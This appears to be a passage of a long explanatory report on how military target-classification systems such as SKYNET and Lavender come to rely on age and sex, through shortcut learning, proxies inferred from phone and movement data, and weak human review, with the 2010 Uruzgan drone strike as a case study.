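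Researchers call this effect gradient starvation, after the gradient, the signal that determines which way training adjusts each weight. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) summarises the theory, which holds that the stronger one feature is, the weaker the network's eventual response to another. The paper notes that the original proof concerned the end result and did not show the gradient shrinking step by step. In the paper's own experiments, networks learned from a few coarse patterns in images although many fine details predicted the label better. The networks could learn from the fine details when no easier pattern was available.

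*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to give the right answer. The networks relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the photograph did not change their predictions. Neither larger networks nor several standard ways of making training more robust fixed this.

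The 2026 work then examined the most important components of networks trained on this task and found that they did encode information about the photographs. A model can evidently contain information about the harder feature without using it in its predictions.

### What the proofs cover

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that training favours the easiest feature in a simple network. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard method of adjusting a network's weights after each small batch of examples. In their model, the label is positive when exactly one of two facts is true, so neither fact alone helps predict it. A third fact nearly always matches the label but is not part of the true rule.

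In a very short first phase of training, the network's weights line up with the shortcut. The shortcut then grows exponentially until the network's predictions depend on it completely. It grows more slowly for most of the remaining training, but is already large enough to suppress the true rule. Accuracy approaches 100 per cent on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and zero where it does not, even after the network has seen enough examples to learn the true rule from a dataset without the shortcut.

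The proof assumes a two-layer network, error-free labels and fresh examples in every batch. It also assumes an extreme correlation, in which the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the number of features grows. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with more exceptions, the network later learned the true rule using separate neurons, but it never fully dropped the shortcut.

In the example town, the rule "men aged 16 to 45 are fighters" would be wrong about 24 per cent of the people, which is far too many exceptions for the theorem to apply. The theorem is more relevant to a training set in which nearly all the fighters are young men and hardly anyone in the comparison group is.

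Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, studied how fast a network learns each feature. In their model, it learns the shortcut faster at first if

s × (2a − 1) > c,

where s is the strength of the shortcut, c the strength of the core feature and a the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. If the shortcut agrees in 95 per cent of examples, it needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature. If it agrees in 76 per cent, as age and sex do in the example town, it needs to be nearly twice as strong.

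This theorem covers only the early part of training. It relies on simplified data and on an approximation, the neural tangent kernel, under which a network behaves almost like a linear model. Fazla and Hashemi also leave "strength" undefined, so an engineer could not use the formula to predict which feature a network would favour. But when they trained a standard network on the bird pictures, the part of its output that depended on the background settled much sooner than the part that depended on the bird, as expected.

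A network that first learns a shortcut may still come to rely on the core feature. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks on coloured digits. The networks learned the colour quickly, but the shape of the digit later came to dominate. Their theory predicts that training on the whole dataset at each step favours the shortcut, while training on small batches favours the core feature. It assumes that separate parts of the network already handle the two features.

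The training method can also affect which features a classifier relies on. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Muon, a method that learns features more evenly, on images of digits that contained a misleading pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because it concentrated on the digit. When the pixel was bright, SGD concentrated on the pixel and Muon did better.

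Noise usually makes networks more likely to learn the shortcut. Li and colleagues found that adding random noise to their images made networks rely more on colour, although the noise carried no information. The 2024 survey also reports that models tend to learn a shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones. A population register rarely records someone's sex wrongly, whereas a camera in the example town constantly misidentifies hoes as weapons. This difference alone would make the classifier rely more on sex, even if the two features were equally informative without the noise.

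### Where the harder feature gets lost

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, investigated which parts of a network are responsible for its reliance on shortcuts. In one task, they trained four kinds of network to identify hair colour. When the training photographs were balanced so that sex gave no clue to hair colour, the networks made errors on about 6 per cent of a balanced test set. Errors rose to about 11 per cent when the researchers replaced 15 out of every 16 training photographs with ones in which sex and hair colour matched the stereotype, and to between 19 and 21 per cent when they replaced 127 out of every 128.

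Tsoy and Konstantinov then trained some layers on balanced photographs and others on skewed ones. No single layer accounted for the shortcut. The earlier layers contributed mostly by picking up the spurious feature, and the later ones by losing the core feature. In the hair task with the stronger skew, training only the final layer on balanced photographs removed 67 to 88 per cent of the extra errors, depending on the network. Most of what the networks needed to recognise hair colour was therefore still available just before the final layer, which fits the finding about the digits and photographs.

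The pattern varied with the dataset and the type of network, and all the tests used images, so it may not carry over to a table of phone records.

### Decision trees start with the biggest gain

SKYNET's best results came from a random forest, which builds decision trees instead of adjusting weights. For each tree, the algorithm tries splitting the training examples on one feature after another and keeps the split that leaves the least uncertainty about the labels. It then repeats the search within each branch.

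A common measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

where p is the share of fighters. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In the example town, where 1 per cent of people are fighters, the entropy is only 0.081 bits, because guessing "civilian" is nearly always right. The gain from a split is the entropy before it minus the average entropy of the two branches, weighted by how many people are in each.

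| Yes-or-no feature | True of fighters | True of civilians | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man aged 16 to 45 | 98% | 24% | 0.018 |
| Film of a rocket launch | 10% | 0.001% | 0.007 |
| Weapon-like sighting | 60% | 30% | 0.003 |

The tree starts with age and sex. The film is almost conclusive, but its gain is less than half as large because analysts have it for only one fighter in ten. Since the gain is an average over the whole town, a weak feature that is available for everyone can have a higher gain than a strong one that is available for only a few people.

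Starting there is reasonable, and if the tree keeps growing, it will next divide the men by whether analysts have film of them, and then by the sightings. But engineers usually limit a tree's growth so that it doesn't memorise its training data, for example by requiring every split to gain a minimum amount of information. If the minimum were 0.01 bits averaged over the town, the tree would stop after its first split and give all 25,000 men in the age band the same score, including those filmed launching rockets.

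A random forest reduces the preference for the easiest feature somewhat. Training usually picks each split from a random selection of the features, so some trees have to start with a different one. It will still pick age or sex most of the time when they are in the selection. SKYNET's slides list neither as an input, but any broad feature, such as how much a phone travels, can have the same advantage.

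Trees also have trouble with facts that matter only in combination. A visit to a warehouse and a call to a certain number may each mean little, but one straight after the other could mean a great deal. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, examined the extreme case, in which neither fact gives any signal alone. A tree that chooses one split at a time then can't tell relevant features from irrelevant ones. Tan and colleagues proved that the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the number of features, and that random forests have the same weakness. Far fewer examples are enough if each combination adds only one new fact to those the tree can already use.

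Their proof assumes independent yes-or-no features, each true half the time, which they accept is unlikely to describe any real dataset. Real evidence of conduct would usually give some signal by itself. Tan and colleagues also showed that the number of examples needed rises steadily as that signal weakens, so the advantage shrinks gradually.

*Unbiased Gradient Boosting Decision Tree with Unbiased Feature Importance* (2023) describes another bias in the search for splits, in a related kind of tree model. A feature with many possible values can be split in many places, so one of those splits is more likely to look good by chance. The algorithm keeps whichever split does best on the training data without checking it on new data. Age in years and the number of phone masts someone has used both have many values, while recorded sex usually has two, so this bias favours age and movement but not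 sex.

### What few positives and many features add

A harder rule needs enough examples to justify it. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as the search for the shortest description of the training labels:

total length = bits to describe the rule + number of examples × extra bits per example.

The extra bits per example measure how badly the rule predicts. A simple rule takes few bits to describe, so it is favoured when there are few examples. Suppose a harder rule takes 300 more bits to describe but saves 0.003 bits per person, about as much as using the weapon-like sighting saves in the example town. The harder rule gives a shorter total description only after 100,000 people.

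Marty and colleagues tested the theory on neural networks that classified coloured digits. As the training data grew, the networks switched features in the order the theory predicted. More data is not always safer, because with enough examples a network may start using complicated cues peculiar to its training data and abandon a simpler rule that would have worked elsewhere.

SKYNET's first training set had seven couriers among 100,007 phones. Listing those seven takes about 104 bits. On this theory, a rule that takes more than 104 bits to describe would never be worth learning, because a list of the couriers would be shorter. A threshold on the number of phone masts visited might be short enough, while a detailed pattern of meetings and calls might not. The NSA used a random forest, whereas Marty and colleagues studied an idealised learner and neural networks, so this is only an analogy.

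If seven fighters are picked at random from the example town, there is an 87 per cent chance that all of them are men aged 16 to 45, and a 48 per cent chance that analysts have no film of any of them launching a rocket. Without such film, the model cannot learn the value of the best evidence in the town, however engineers train it, although it can learn about age and sex from almost any seven fighters.

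Having more features increases the risk of accidental matches. Suppose 80 independent yes-or-no features have nothing to do with being a courier, and each is true of half the population. The chance that seven couriers all match on a given feature is 1 in 64, so on average slightly more than one of the 80 will seem common to all couriers. *Learning Decision Trees as Amortized Structure Inference* (2025) found that random forests became much less accurate as researchers added irrelevant features, even though the true rule stayed the same.

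The NSA's practice of leaving one courier out of training would expose many of these coincidences, because a feature that six couriers share by chance will often fail to identify the seventh.

### A true difference, a shortcut, or both

Whether sex is a shortcut depends on the people a model scores. In the example town, age and sex reflect a true group difference and are as informative about new people as about the training examples, so they are not shortcuts under the formal definition. They would be shortcuts if the difference existed only in the training data, for instance because officials had recorded dead men as combatants and dead women as civilians regardless of what they had done.

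The link between these features and hostile intent is often partly real. Suppose 80 per cent of the fighters in a town are men aged 16 to 45, but such men make up 98 per cent of the known fighters because the intelligence service has seldom looked at anyone else. The model learns that the odds of being a fighter are about 150 times as high for these men as for other people, when the true ratio is about 12. Sex and age are still useful evidence, but the model gives them far too much weight.

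Correcting the error would do little for innocent young men. The estimated chance that a man in the age band is a fighter would fall only from 3.9 to 3.2 per cent, while the chance for everyone else would rise from 0.03 to 0.27 per cent. Removing a shortcut can make a model more accurate and still leave most of the suspicion on the same people.

Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, studied six image models used to detect eye and chest diseases. Removing information about age and sex made the disease predictions worse in all 12 combinations of model, disease and dataset. AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, fell by between 0.008 and 0.090. The models may have been using age and sex to guess who was ill. Or the diseases may change an image in some of the same ways as ageing, so that removing age also removed real signs of illness.

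Sharma repeated the test on pairs of sick and healthy patients of nearly the same age and, except in the smallest dataset, the same sex. The losses then fell below 0.005, the smallest effect the test could reliably detect. Sharma concluded that age and sex had served as shortcuts. But glaucoma does become more common with age, so a patient's age could also help a model in an ordinary clinic. In the dataset with the largest losses, the healthy patients were younger than the sick ones because of how the researchers had assembled it, so it probably exaggerated a real difference in age.

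Further training increased the model's reliance on age in that dataset, which had only 420 eyes. Among healthy eyes, the correlation between a model's glaucoma score and the patient's age rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50, while its overall accuracy barely changed. In a larger dataset where age had less to do with the diagnosis, the same procedure improved accuracy substantially and raised the correlation only from 0.11 to about 0.15. Sharma could not tell whether the size of the dataset or its mix of ages explained the difference.

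Uneven results across groups don't prove that a model has learned a shortcut. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022) found no clear pattern of shortcut learning in a skin-disease model, even though the model encoded age and performed unequally across ages, and age was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) points to earlier work arguing that performance gaps are hard to interpret because groups may also differ in how common a disease is and how reliable its labels are. Both problems would be severe for a target classifier, because an army knows neither the true share of fighters in each group nor how many of its labels are wrong.

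The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better labels and a more representative sample can weaken a shortcut, and should make the model more accurate where the army uses it. They will not stop a model from relying on a true difference, since even a perfectly trained model would use it. An army that doesn't want people's age and sex to count against them has to choose not to use those features, or require evidence of conduct, and may have to accept lower average accuracy. If the link is partly real and partly an artefact, the army needs both kinds of remedy. No published experiment has tested a real target classifier to see whether the link is real, an artefact or both.

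A real link between a feature and hostile intent can do some of the same damage as a shortcut. In the invented training set, learning about age and sex cut the pressure in training to use the weapons store as a sign to a thirteenth. The reduction would have been the same whether the link between young men and fighting was real or accidental.

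## How phones, movement and body shape reveal age and sex

A model can learn substitutes for age and sex even if an army deletes both columns from its data to keep them from counting against people. The model would still have records of when people phone, where they sleep and perhaps how they look from a drone. Men and women differ somewhat in all of these, as do people of different ages, and training can combine the differences even if nobody intends it.

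### How a model rebuilds a deleted column

The example town has 25,000 men aged 16 to 45, of whom 980 are fighters, and 75,000 other people, of whom 20 are. Suppose that 80 per cent of the men in the age band, but only 10 per cent of everyone else, often phone building sites before eight in the morning. Within each group, fighters make these calls exactly as often as civilians do, so the calls have nothing to do with fighting. An engineer fits a linear regression:

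chance of being a fighter = a + b × (man aged 16 to 45) + c × (early calls).

Each bracket is 1 if the description fits the person and 0 if it doesn't. With both columns in the data, b is 3.9 percentage points and c is zero, because the calls add nothing once the model has the person's group. If the engineer deletes the first column and fits the model again, the weight on early calls becomes

new c = old c + b × d,

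where d is the share of men aged 16 to 45 among people who make early calls, minus their share among people who don't. These shares are 73 and 7 per cent, so d is 0.66 and c rises from zero to about 2.6 percentage points. Phoning a building site now counts as evidence of being a fighter.

The deletion moved some of the suspicion from young men to other people who make early calls. The 5,000 men in the age band who don't make early calls now score 0.3 per cent instead of 3.9. But 7,500 women, children and older men who do make them score 2.9 per cent, about a hundred times as much as before.

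A model can infer a person's sex more accurately by combining more clues. If each of 25 independent clues is true of 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, a guess based on one clue is right 60 per cent of the time, while a guess based on the majority of all 25 is right about 85 per cent. Real clues overlap, so a model would need more than 25 to reach the same accuracy, but phone records can supply hundreds.

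Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, called such a substitute a "redundant encoding" of the group. They were writing mainly about online advertising, where companies hold years of records on each person, and argued that ignoring sex or race doesn't work because a person's history may reveal it. For instance, deleting the "sex" and "interested in" fields from a gay man's Facebook profile would do little to hide that he is gay, because an informal study had predicted whether men were gay from the sexual preferences of their male friends. The people who use the data may not know that such an encoding exists.

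A feature can differ between groups without being a proxy for group membership. In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to genetic testing for cancer risk. Members are more likely to come from families with these cancers. Membership would probably stop predicting claims if the model had everyone's genetic results, so it is a proxy for genes. Membership would still predict claims if the model had everyone's race instead, so it is not a proxy for race, even though most of the customers charged more are black.

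The same check works in the example town. Among men aged 16 to 45, those who phone building sites early are no more likely to be fighters than those who don't, so the calls are only a stand-in for age and sex. Visits to a weapons store would still distinguish fighters from civilians within that group.

Prince and Schwarcz consider proxy discrimination by AI "virtually inevitable" when the law forbids the use of a predictive trait and no permitted data captures the same information more directly. A target classifier is in much the same position with most people, because it has no evidence of their conduct. The risk is lower when the trait only stands in for something the model could measure. If cameras could reliably tell a rifle from a hoe, a classifier would gain less from inferring sex from other data.

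Calling proxy discrimination "inevitable" assumes that the remaining data can reveal the trait, and even then a model may not use the data that way. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) distinguishes a feature's capacity to act as a proxy from a model's use of it as one. In a linear regression, the weight on the proxy indicates use, as c did in the town example. Experiments that predict sex from phone records measure only capacity, so they cannot show that any army's classifier uses phone records as a proxy for sex.

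Deleting the age and sex columns may also help in a way that the regression doesn't show. In the invented training set with the weapons store, the model learned little from the visits because it could use both columns from the start of training. If it had to infer age and sex from hundreds of phone features, it would learn to use them more slowly and might give the visits more weight.

### What phone records reveal

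Felbo, Sundsøy and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling the Temporal Nature of Human Behavior for Demographics Prediction*, predicted age and sex from 14 weeks of phone records for 150,000 people in a Western European country. For each person and week, they made grids of the hourly number of calls, texts and contacts in each direction and the length of the calls, without any locations. They trained a neural network on 100,000 people and tested their method on 40,000 others. It identified sex correctly 79.7 per cent of the time, compared with 56.3 per cent for always guessing the larger group. It identified which of three age bands a person belonged to 63.1 per cent of the time, compared with 35.7 per cent for guessing.

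Much of the information about sex came from how heavily people used their phones. When the researchers shuffled the hours of the week, so that only the amount of use remained, a simpler version of the method still got sex right 70.4 per cent of the time, down from 78.3. The timing of phone use seems to have reflected working life. In the week that the network classed most confidently as a man's, the phone's owner contacted many people between 7 am and 4 pm on working days, while in the week it classed most confidently as a woman's, the contacts were spread across the day. A woman with working hours typical of men would presumably be harder to classify.

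A Syrian study is closer to the setting of a target classifier, because the country was at war. The phone company SyriaTel wanted to know who used each phone, since the user is sometimes not the registered owner. For *Predicting customer's gender and age depending on mobile phone data*, Al-Zuabi, Jafar and Aljoumaa (2019) spent about six months establishing the true age and sex of more than 18,000 customers. They then removed the age and sex recorded in the contracts and trained models on 220 features of each customer's calls, texts, movements and subscriptions.

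Their best model identified sex correctly 85.6 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for always guessing "male". For three age bands between 18 and 60, it was right 65.5 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for always guessing the largest band. The strongest clues to sex included subscriptions to services aimed at young girls and how much the lengths of a person's incoming calls varied. An engineer trying to hide sex from a classifier would probably think of removing the subscriptions, but might leave in the call lengths because they look harmless.

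Al-Zuabi and colleagues set the contract data aside partly because it was unreliable. If an army's register were equally unreliable, a model might infer a phone user's sex more accurately than the deleted column had recorded it.

Al-Zuabi and colleagues list studies elsewhere that had similar success. One, of 500,000 customers in Mexico, reached 81.4 per cent for sex, and another, in South Asia, reached 79.7 per cent. But the researchers warn that the useful clues may differ between societies. They attribute the varied calls of Syrian men to a conservative society in which men deal with business contacts as well as family and friends. A model that relied on this clue might do badly in a country where women do the same.

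Age is harder to predict, and neither study included anyone under 18, so the studies do not show whether phone records can be used to distinguish a 15-year-old boy from a 20-year-old man. This matters if the classifier treats the first as a child and the second as a likely fighter.

### What movement reveals

Location data on its own seems to reveal much less about a person's sex. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026) tested this on 5,000 residents of Shenzhen, China, using 18 features from less than a week of phone locations, such as how far people ranged and how regularly they returned to the same places. The AUC was only 0.559 for sex and 0.555 for being 40 or older, when guessing would give 0.5. Movement predicted income better, with an AUC of 0.708.

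Uğurel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals*, found that sex was nearly as hard to predict from travel surveys of about 16,600 people in the Seattle region, with AUCs between 0.56 and 0.63 depending on the model and features. Age was much easier to predict, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.85. But the sample ran from small children to people over 75, and the strongest clue to age was the share of trips made to school. The survey diaries also recorded the purpose of each trip, which an army would have to infer from locations.

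The Shenzhen study also shows that demographic labels can change a model's predictions without making them more accurate. The researchers asked GPT-5.5, a language model, to predict where people would go next from their past movements. Adding a person's sex, age band, occupation and income changed its top prediction in 27.9 per cent of cases, but did not detectably improve its accuracy. When the researchers gave it another person's details instead, accuracy fell from 20.4 to 15.0 per cent.

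A classifier that flags extreme travellers can select mostly men even when the AUC is only 0.56. Suppose that the amounts men and women travel follow two bell curves of the same width, separated just enough to give that AUC. If 0.6 per cent of women exceed a threshold, 1.1 per cent of men will exceed it, so in a population with equal numbers of men and women, nearly two-thirds of the people above it will be men. SKYNET was used to find unusual travellers of this kind, people whose phones moved like couriers' phones.

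*Women's mobility networks enable more efficient travel* (de Sojo, Lehmann and Alessandretti, 2026) studied smartphone traces from 543,155 people in ten countries. The typical man made about 81 visits a month and the typical woman about 76, but men were over-represented among both the most active and the least active people. Women were more likely to link two stops in one trip, while men more often went somewhere and came straight back.

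The direction of these differences depends on the place and the measure. Women in the ten-country study visited slightly more different places than men did. *Gender gaps in urban mobility* (2019) used phone records from Santiago, Chile, and found that women there visited fewer places than men and concentrated their time in a few of them. In *Estimation of Contextual Exposure to HIV from GPS Data* (2025), women were active in a greater variety of places, partly because the study included more women than men, and age made no significant difference to how widely people moved. A classifier that learns to infer sex from movement in one city could therefore systematically misclassify people in another.

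### What a body reveals from above

A model can pick up age and sex from images even when it is trained for another task, as in the experiments on hair colour and eye disease. The information was in the pictures themselves, so deleting a data column could not remove it.

Drone video also provides images, though much poorer ones. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional army that uses AI to choose targets. The story is based on technology that Airwars says advanced militaries already use. A drone films four people loading large boxes into trucks at a disused community centre. The software classifies them as military-aged males based on their "size and gait". An analyst concludes that the boxes probably relate to recent attacks and recommends an urgent strike.

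The label contains no information about what is in the boxes, but the analyst receives it as though the drone had observed something relevant. If the army also feeds the label to a target classifier, it directly restores the information from the deleted columns under a new name, with added errors.

Size is only a moderately good guide to age and sex. Suppose a town has equal numbers of adult men and women, averaging 175 and 162 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 7 centimetres in each group. A rule that calls everyone over 168.5 centimetres a man would be right about 82 per cent of the time. If the software's height estimates had errors with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, accuracy would fall to about 70 per cent. Height is even less useful for telling a grown man from a tall boy. Gait may add some information, but people walk differently when they are injured or carrying heavy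 boxes, and long clothes hide their legs.

In *Does Military AI Have Gender?*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Chandler (2021) notes that image detection recognised men at higher rates than women. If software overlooks the women in a mixed group, the analyst will see a group of men. Chandler also warns that existing norms of war might make models less likely to identify civilian men as non-combatants. Being recognised more reliably as men would then put these civilians at a disadvantage.

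### Who else travels, changes phones and gathers

A classifier can also count movement against someone when it has not inferred their age and sex. Couriers, commanders and arms smugglers travel a lot, and fighters who fear surveillance change phones, but these habits are weak evidence because many civilians share them.

Traders and bus drivers travel between the same towns every week, as do nurses who serve several villages and labourers who follow the harvest. Reporters go where the fighting is and meet people on both sides, as Al Jazeera's Ahmad Zaidan did. Researchers who study ordinary mobility sometimes leave out the people with the most unusual work. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* excluded food couriers and taxi drivers because dispatchers decide so much of their movement, but a system that scores a whole population has to include them.

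People change phones because the old one broke or was stolen, or because another network has better coverage. Several people sharing phones may also look like one person changing them. In SyriaTel's records, one customer could hold several subscriptions, and the person using a phone was not always its registered owner. If a displaced family of six shares two working phones, the data may seem to show one person constantly switching devices and contacts. Some civilians also change phones to avoid surveillance, for instance because they talk to journalists or fear the local armed group.

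A wedding brings together people whose phones are seldom in the same place, and the guests often arrive in convoy. Where men and women celebrate separately, half of the wedding looks like a gathering of men. Funerals, Friday prayers and bread queues produce similar clusters. The people loading trucks in the Airwars story could equally be moving food aid. In 2021, American forces killed an aid worker in Kabul because the aid work looked suspicious from the air.

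Several weak signs together can look stronger than they are. Suppose that 10 per cent of civilians travel often, 10 per cent change phones and 10 per cent meet in groups of men. If these habits were independent, only one civilian in a thousand would have all three, or about 100 in the example town. But a trader may travel for a living, buy a local SIM card in each region and meet other traders at the market. If 3 per cent of civilians live like this, at least 3 per cent show all three signs, or about 3,000 in the town.

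Movement is much better evidence when it connects a person to a particular act. If a phone was at five different sites, each just before a rocket was launched there, its presence would be hard to explain innocently. But if all five rockets came from the same orchard, the phone might belong to the farmer next door. A feature such as "number of phone masts used" leaves out the useful information, which is where the person was at a certain moment and who else had a reason to be there.

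### When war changes what is normal

A movement feature can be accurate when engineers train the model but become misleading within days. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a SIPRI paper by Blanchard and Bruun (2024), lists use in a context the designers did not anticipate as one of three main sources of bias. Its example is a self-driving car that performs better in London because its training data came from there. A war can change the context even if the army uses the model only where its training data was collected.

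Suppose that before an offensive, 60 per cent of the example town's fighters had changed address in the past three months, but only 2 per cent of its civilians had. A change of address then multiplied the odds that someone was a fighter by 30. It raised the chance from 3.9 to 55 per cent for a man aged 16 to 45, and from about 0.03 to 0.8 per cent for anyone else. If the army then ordered several districts to evacuate and half of all civilians moved, the correct multiplier would fall to 60 ÷ 50, or 1.2, but the model would still use 30.

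| Men aged 16 to 45 who changed address | Before the evacuation | After the evacuation |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 480 | 12,010 |
| Fighters | 588 | 588 |
| Model's estimated chance for each man | 55% | 55% |
| True chance | 55% | 4.7% |

If the army lists everyone above 50 per cent, its list grows from 1,068 men to 12,598, with no new fighters. Women who fled the same districts stay far below the threshold. The error comes from the weight the model gives to changing address, but age and sex determine whom it harms. Deleting the age and sex columns would not reliably prevent this if the model could infer them from phone records.

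Uğurel and colleagues measured a milder change of this kind. They trained models on the Seattle surveys from 2017 and 2019 and tested them on the 2023 survey, after the pandemic had altered how people travelled. The AUC fell from 0.56–0.63 to 0.51–0.57 for sex, and from 0.82–0.85 to 0.78–0.83 for age. Some of the decline may reflect differences in who answered the surveys. Adding more detailed features also helped less in 2023, which suggests that some of them had captured habits specific to the earlier years. The researchers left out the 2021 survey because COVID-19 had disrupted travel so heavily, whereas an army would be using its model during such a disruption.

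When half a town flees, the change is far larger than any in the Seattle surveys. Displaced people sleep in new places, travel for water instead of work and phone relatives at all hours.

Displacement can also change the clues a model uses to infer sex. Al-Zuabi and colleagues explain that Syrian men's calls were more varied because men dealt with business as well as family. A widow who takes over her husband's shop, or a mother who spends her days phoning landlords, aid agencies and officials, may start to produce the same pattern. The model could then rate her as more suspicious because her calls resemble men's, while a man who had lost his job and stopped making business calls might be rated less suspicious than before.

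## How human review and strike records confirm the proxy

Human review before a strike and records of who was killed are both weak safeguards against errors caused by demographic proxies. A reviewer who looks at the same trait as the model will approve most of its errors. If the army then records dead men as enemies, it will count those errors as successes instead of learning to avoid them.

### Checking that the target is a man

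The Israeli officers who spoke to Abraham said that before the army bombed the home of a supposed junior militant whom Lavender had marked, it required them to check only that the target was male. They could do this by listening to the person's voice. B., the senior officer, spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

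Since the army believed the military wings had no women, a woman on the list was probably there by mistake. B. said that officers checked more at first, but stopped once they came to rely on the system.

The check finds women whom the model has wrongly flagged, but it reveals almost nothing about the men. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model flags 1,000 people, made up of 900 fighters, 95 civilian men and five civilian women. At 20 seconds a name, the check takes about five and a half hours and removes only the five women. Precision rises from 90 per cent to 90.5 per cent (900 ÷ 995).

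The same check would remove more civilians if the model had ignored sex. If 50 of the 100 civilians on the list were women, the check would remove all 50 and raise precision to 94.7 per cent. Checking for men therefore helps least when the model has already relied heavily on sex, and in either case all the civilians left on the list are men.

Other evidence can help even if it is unreliable. Suppose analysts read each person's intercepted messages and remove 50 civilians from the army's list, half of the civilians on it, along with 45 fighters, or 5 per cent, by mistake. That leaves 855 fighters and 50 civilians, a precision of 94.5 per cent.

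B. gave an example of an error that the male-only check would miss. If a militant gave his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man", the army would bomb that person at home with his family. If he gave it to his wife, an officer would hear a woman's voice and stop.

Even the sex of a target can be hard to tell from the air. According to The Intercept (2023), an American task force in Somalia mistook a woman and a child for an adult male in 2018 and killed them both. A Pentagon investigation acknowledged the deaths but found that the task force had followed standard procedures.

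The Israeli military (IDF) denies that its review is so limited, and says that an analyst must examine every target and may not rely solely on the Lavender database. An officer who also heard a man's voice on the phone would satisfy the rule about the database. But the IDF says its analysts must also establish that the person meets the legal definition of a target, and a man's voice cannot show that. If the officers' account is accurate, either they broke the procedure or their superiors had relaxed it.

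### Why reviewers defer

A reviewer with more time may still follow the machine's recommendation. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues asked volunteers to classify briefly shown images as enemies or civilians and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent. They were not trained officers, and they could check the advice only against their memory of a brief image. An intelligence officer has a file to consult, but cannot read much of it in 20 seconds.

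Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, found that people's deference to AI varied with their experience of it. They tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simulated task of identifying aircraft, with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

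Deferring to a machine that is usually right can also be sensible. An officer whose own quick judgement is right 80 per cent of the time will make fewer mistakes by always agreeing with a system that is right 90 per cent of the time. But an officer who always agrees catches none of the system's errors. Witnesses warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

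### Three vehicles in Uruzgan

People can make the same mistakes without a classifier. On 21 February 2010, the crew of an American Predator drone spent nearly four hours watching three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. Helicopters then destroyed the vehicles, killing as many as 23 civilians. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, analysed the transcript of the crew's conversation, which he describes as the only public record of a drone crew's work during a live operation.

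An American special forces team was searching a village for a Taliban explosives factory, and intercepted messages suggested that fighters were gathering to attack the team. The only connection between the vehicles and those messages was that they were in the same area. Still, the soldier directing aircraft for the team said almost at once that "those vehicles are bad" and that they would have to work on "trying to get enough to engage".

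The drone crew looked for weapons first. The infrared camera showed cold spots on some passengers' chests, and the pilot explained that people in the area had been wrapping their weapons in their clothes to hide them. The crew therefore treated the lack of visible weapons as evidence of concealment. Looking for weapons couldn't clear anyone, because the crew would count either result against the passengers. The crew later identified three rifles, but the passengers had none.

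Image analysts in Florida, watching the same video, reported children near the vehicles. The crew objected, and the pilot asked why the analysts were so quick to call children but not a rifle. He said a child helping a military-aged male (MAM) was guilty. Two hours later he told the ground controller that the analysts saw "21 MAMs, no females and two possible children", although the word "possible" was not in their original report. The controller asked whether he meant teenagers or toddlers. The crew settled on adolescents, the analysts agreed, and the controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

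That exchange took about two minutes. Holder observes that only the words for what was happening on the ground had changed. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* describes a similar shift earlier in the morning, when the crew stopped calling the passengers "individuals" and "guys" and started calling them MAMs.

The crew and the controller also took the vehicles' movements as hostile. When the vehicles turned west, away from the American team, the crew described the turn as flanking, a manoeuvre to attack from the side. The vehicles were 21 kilometres from the village when the helicopters attacked. When the passengers stopped to pray, the pilot said, "This is definitely it, this is their force." The passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group that the Taliban had persecuted, and they were travelling together in the dark for safety.

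Major General Timothy McHale, who led the military's inquiry, found no breach of the law of war or the rules of engagement, but he strongly criticised the crew for failing to pass on the analysts' assessments. The official summary, U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), concluded that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force. It also blamed command posts that failed to analyse the situation. The commander in Afghanistan reprimanded four officers and admonished two others.

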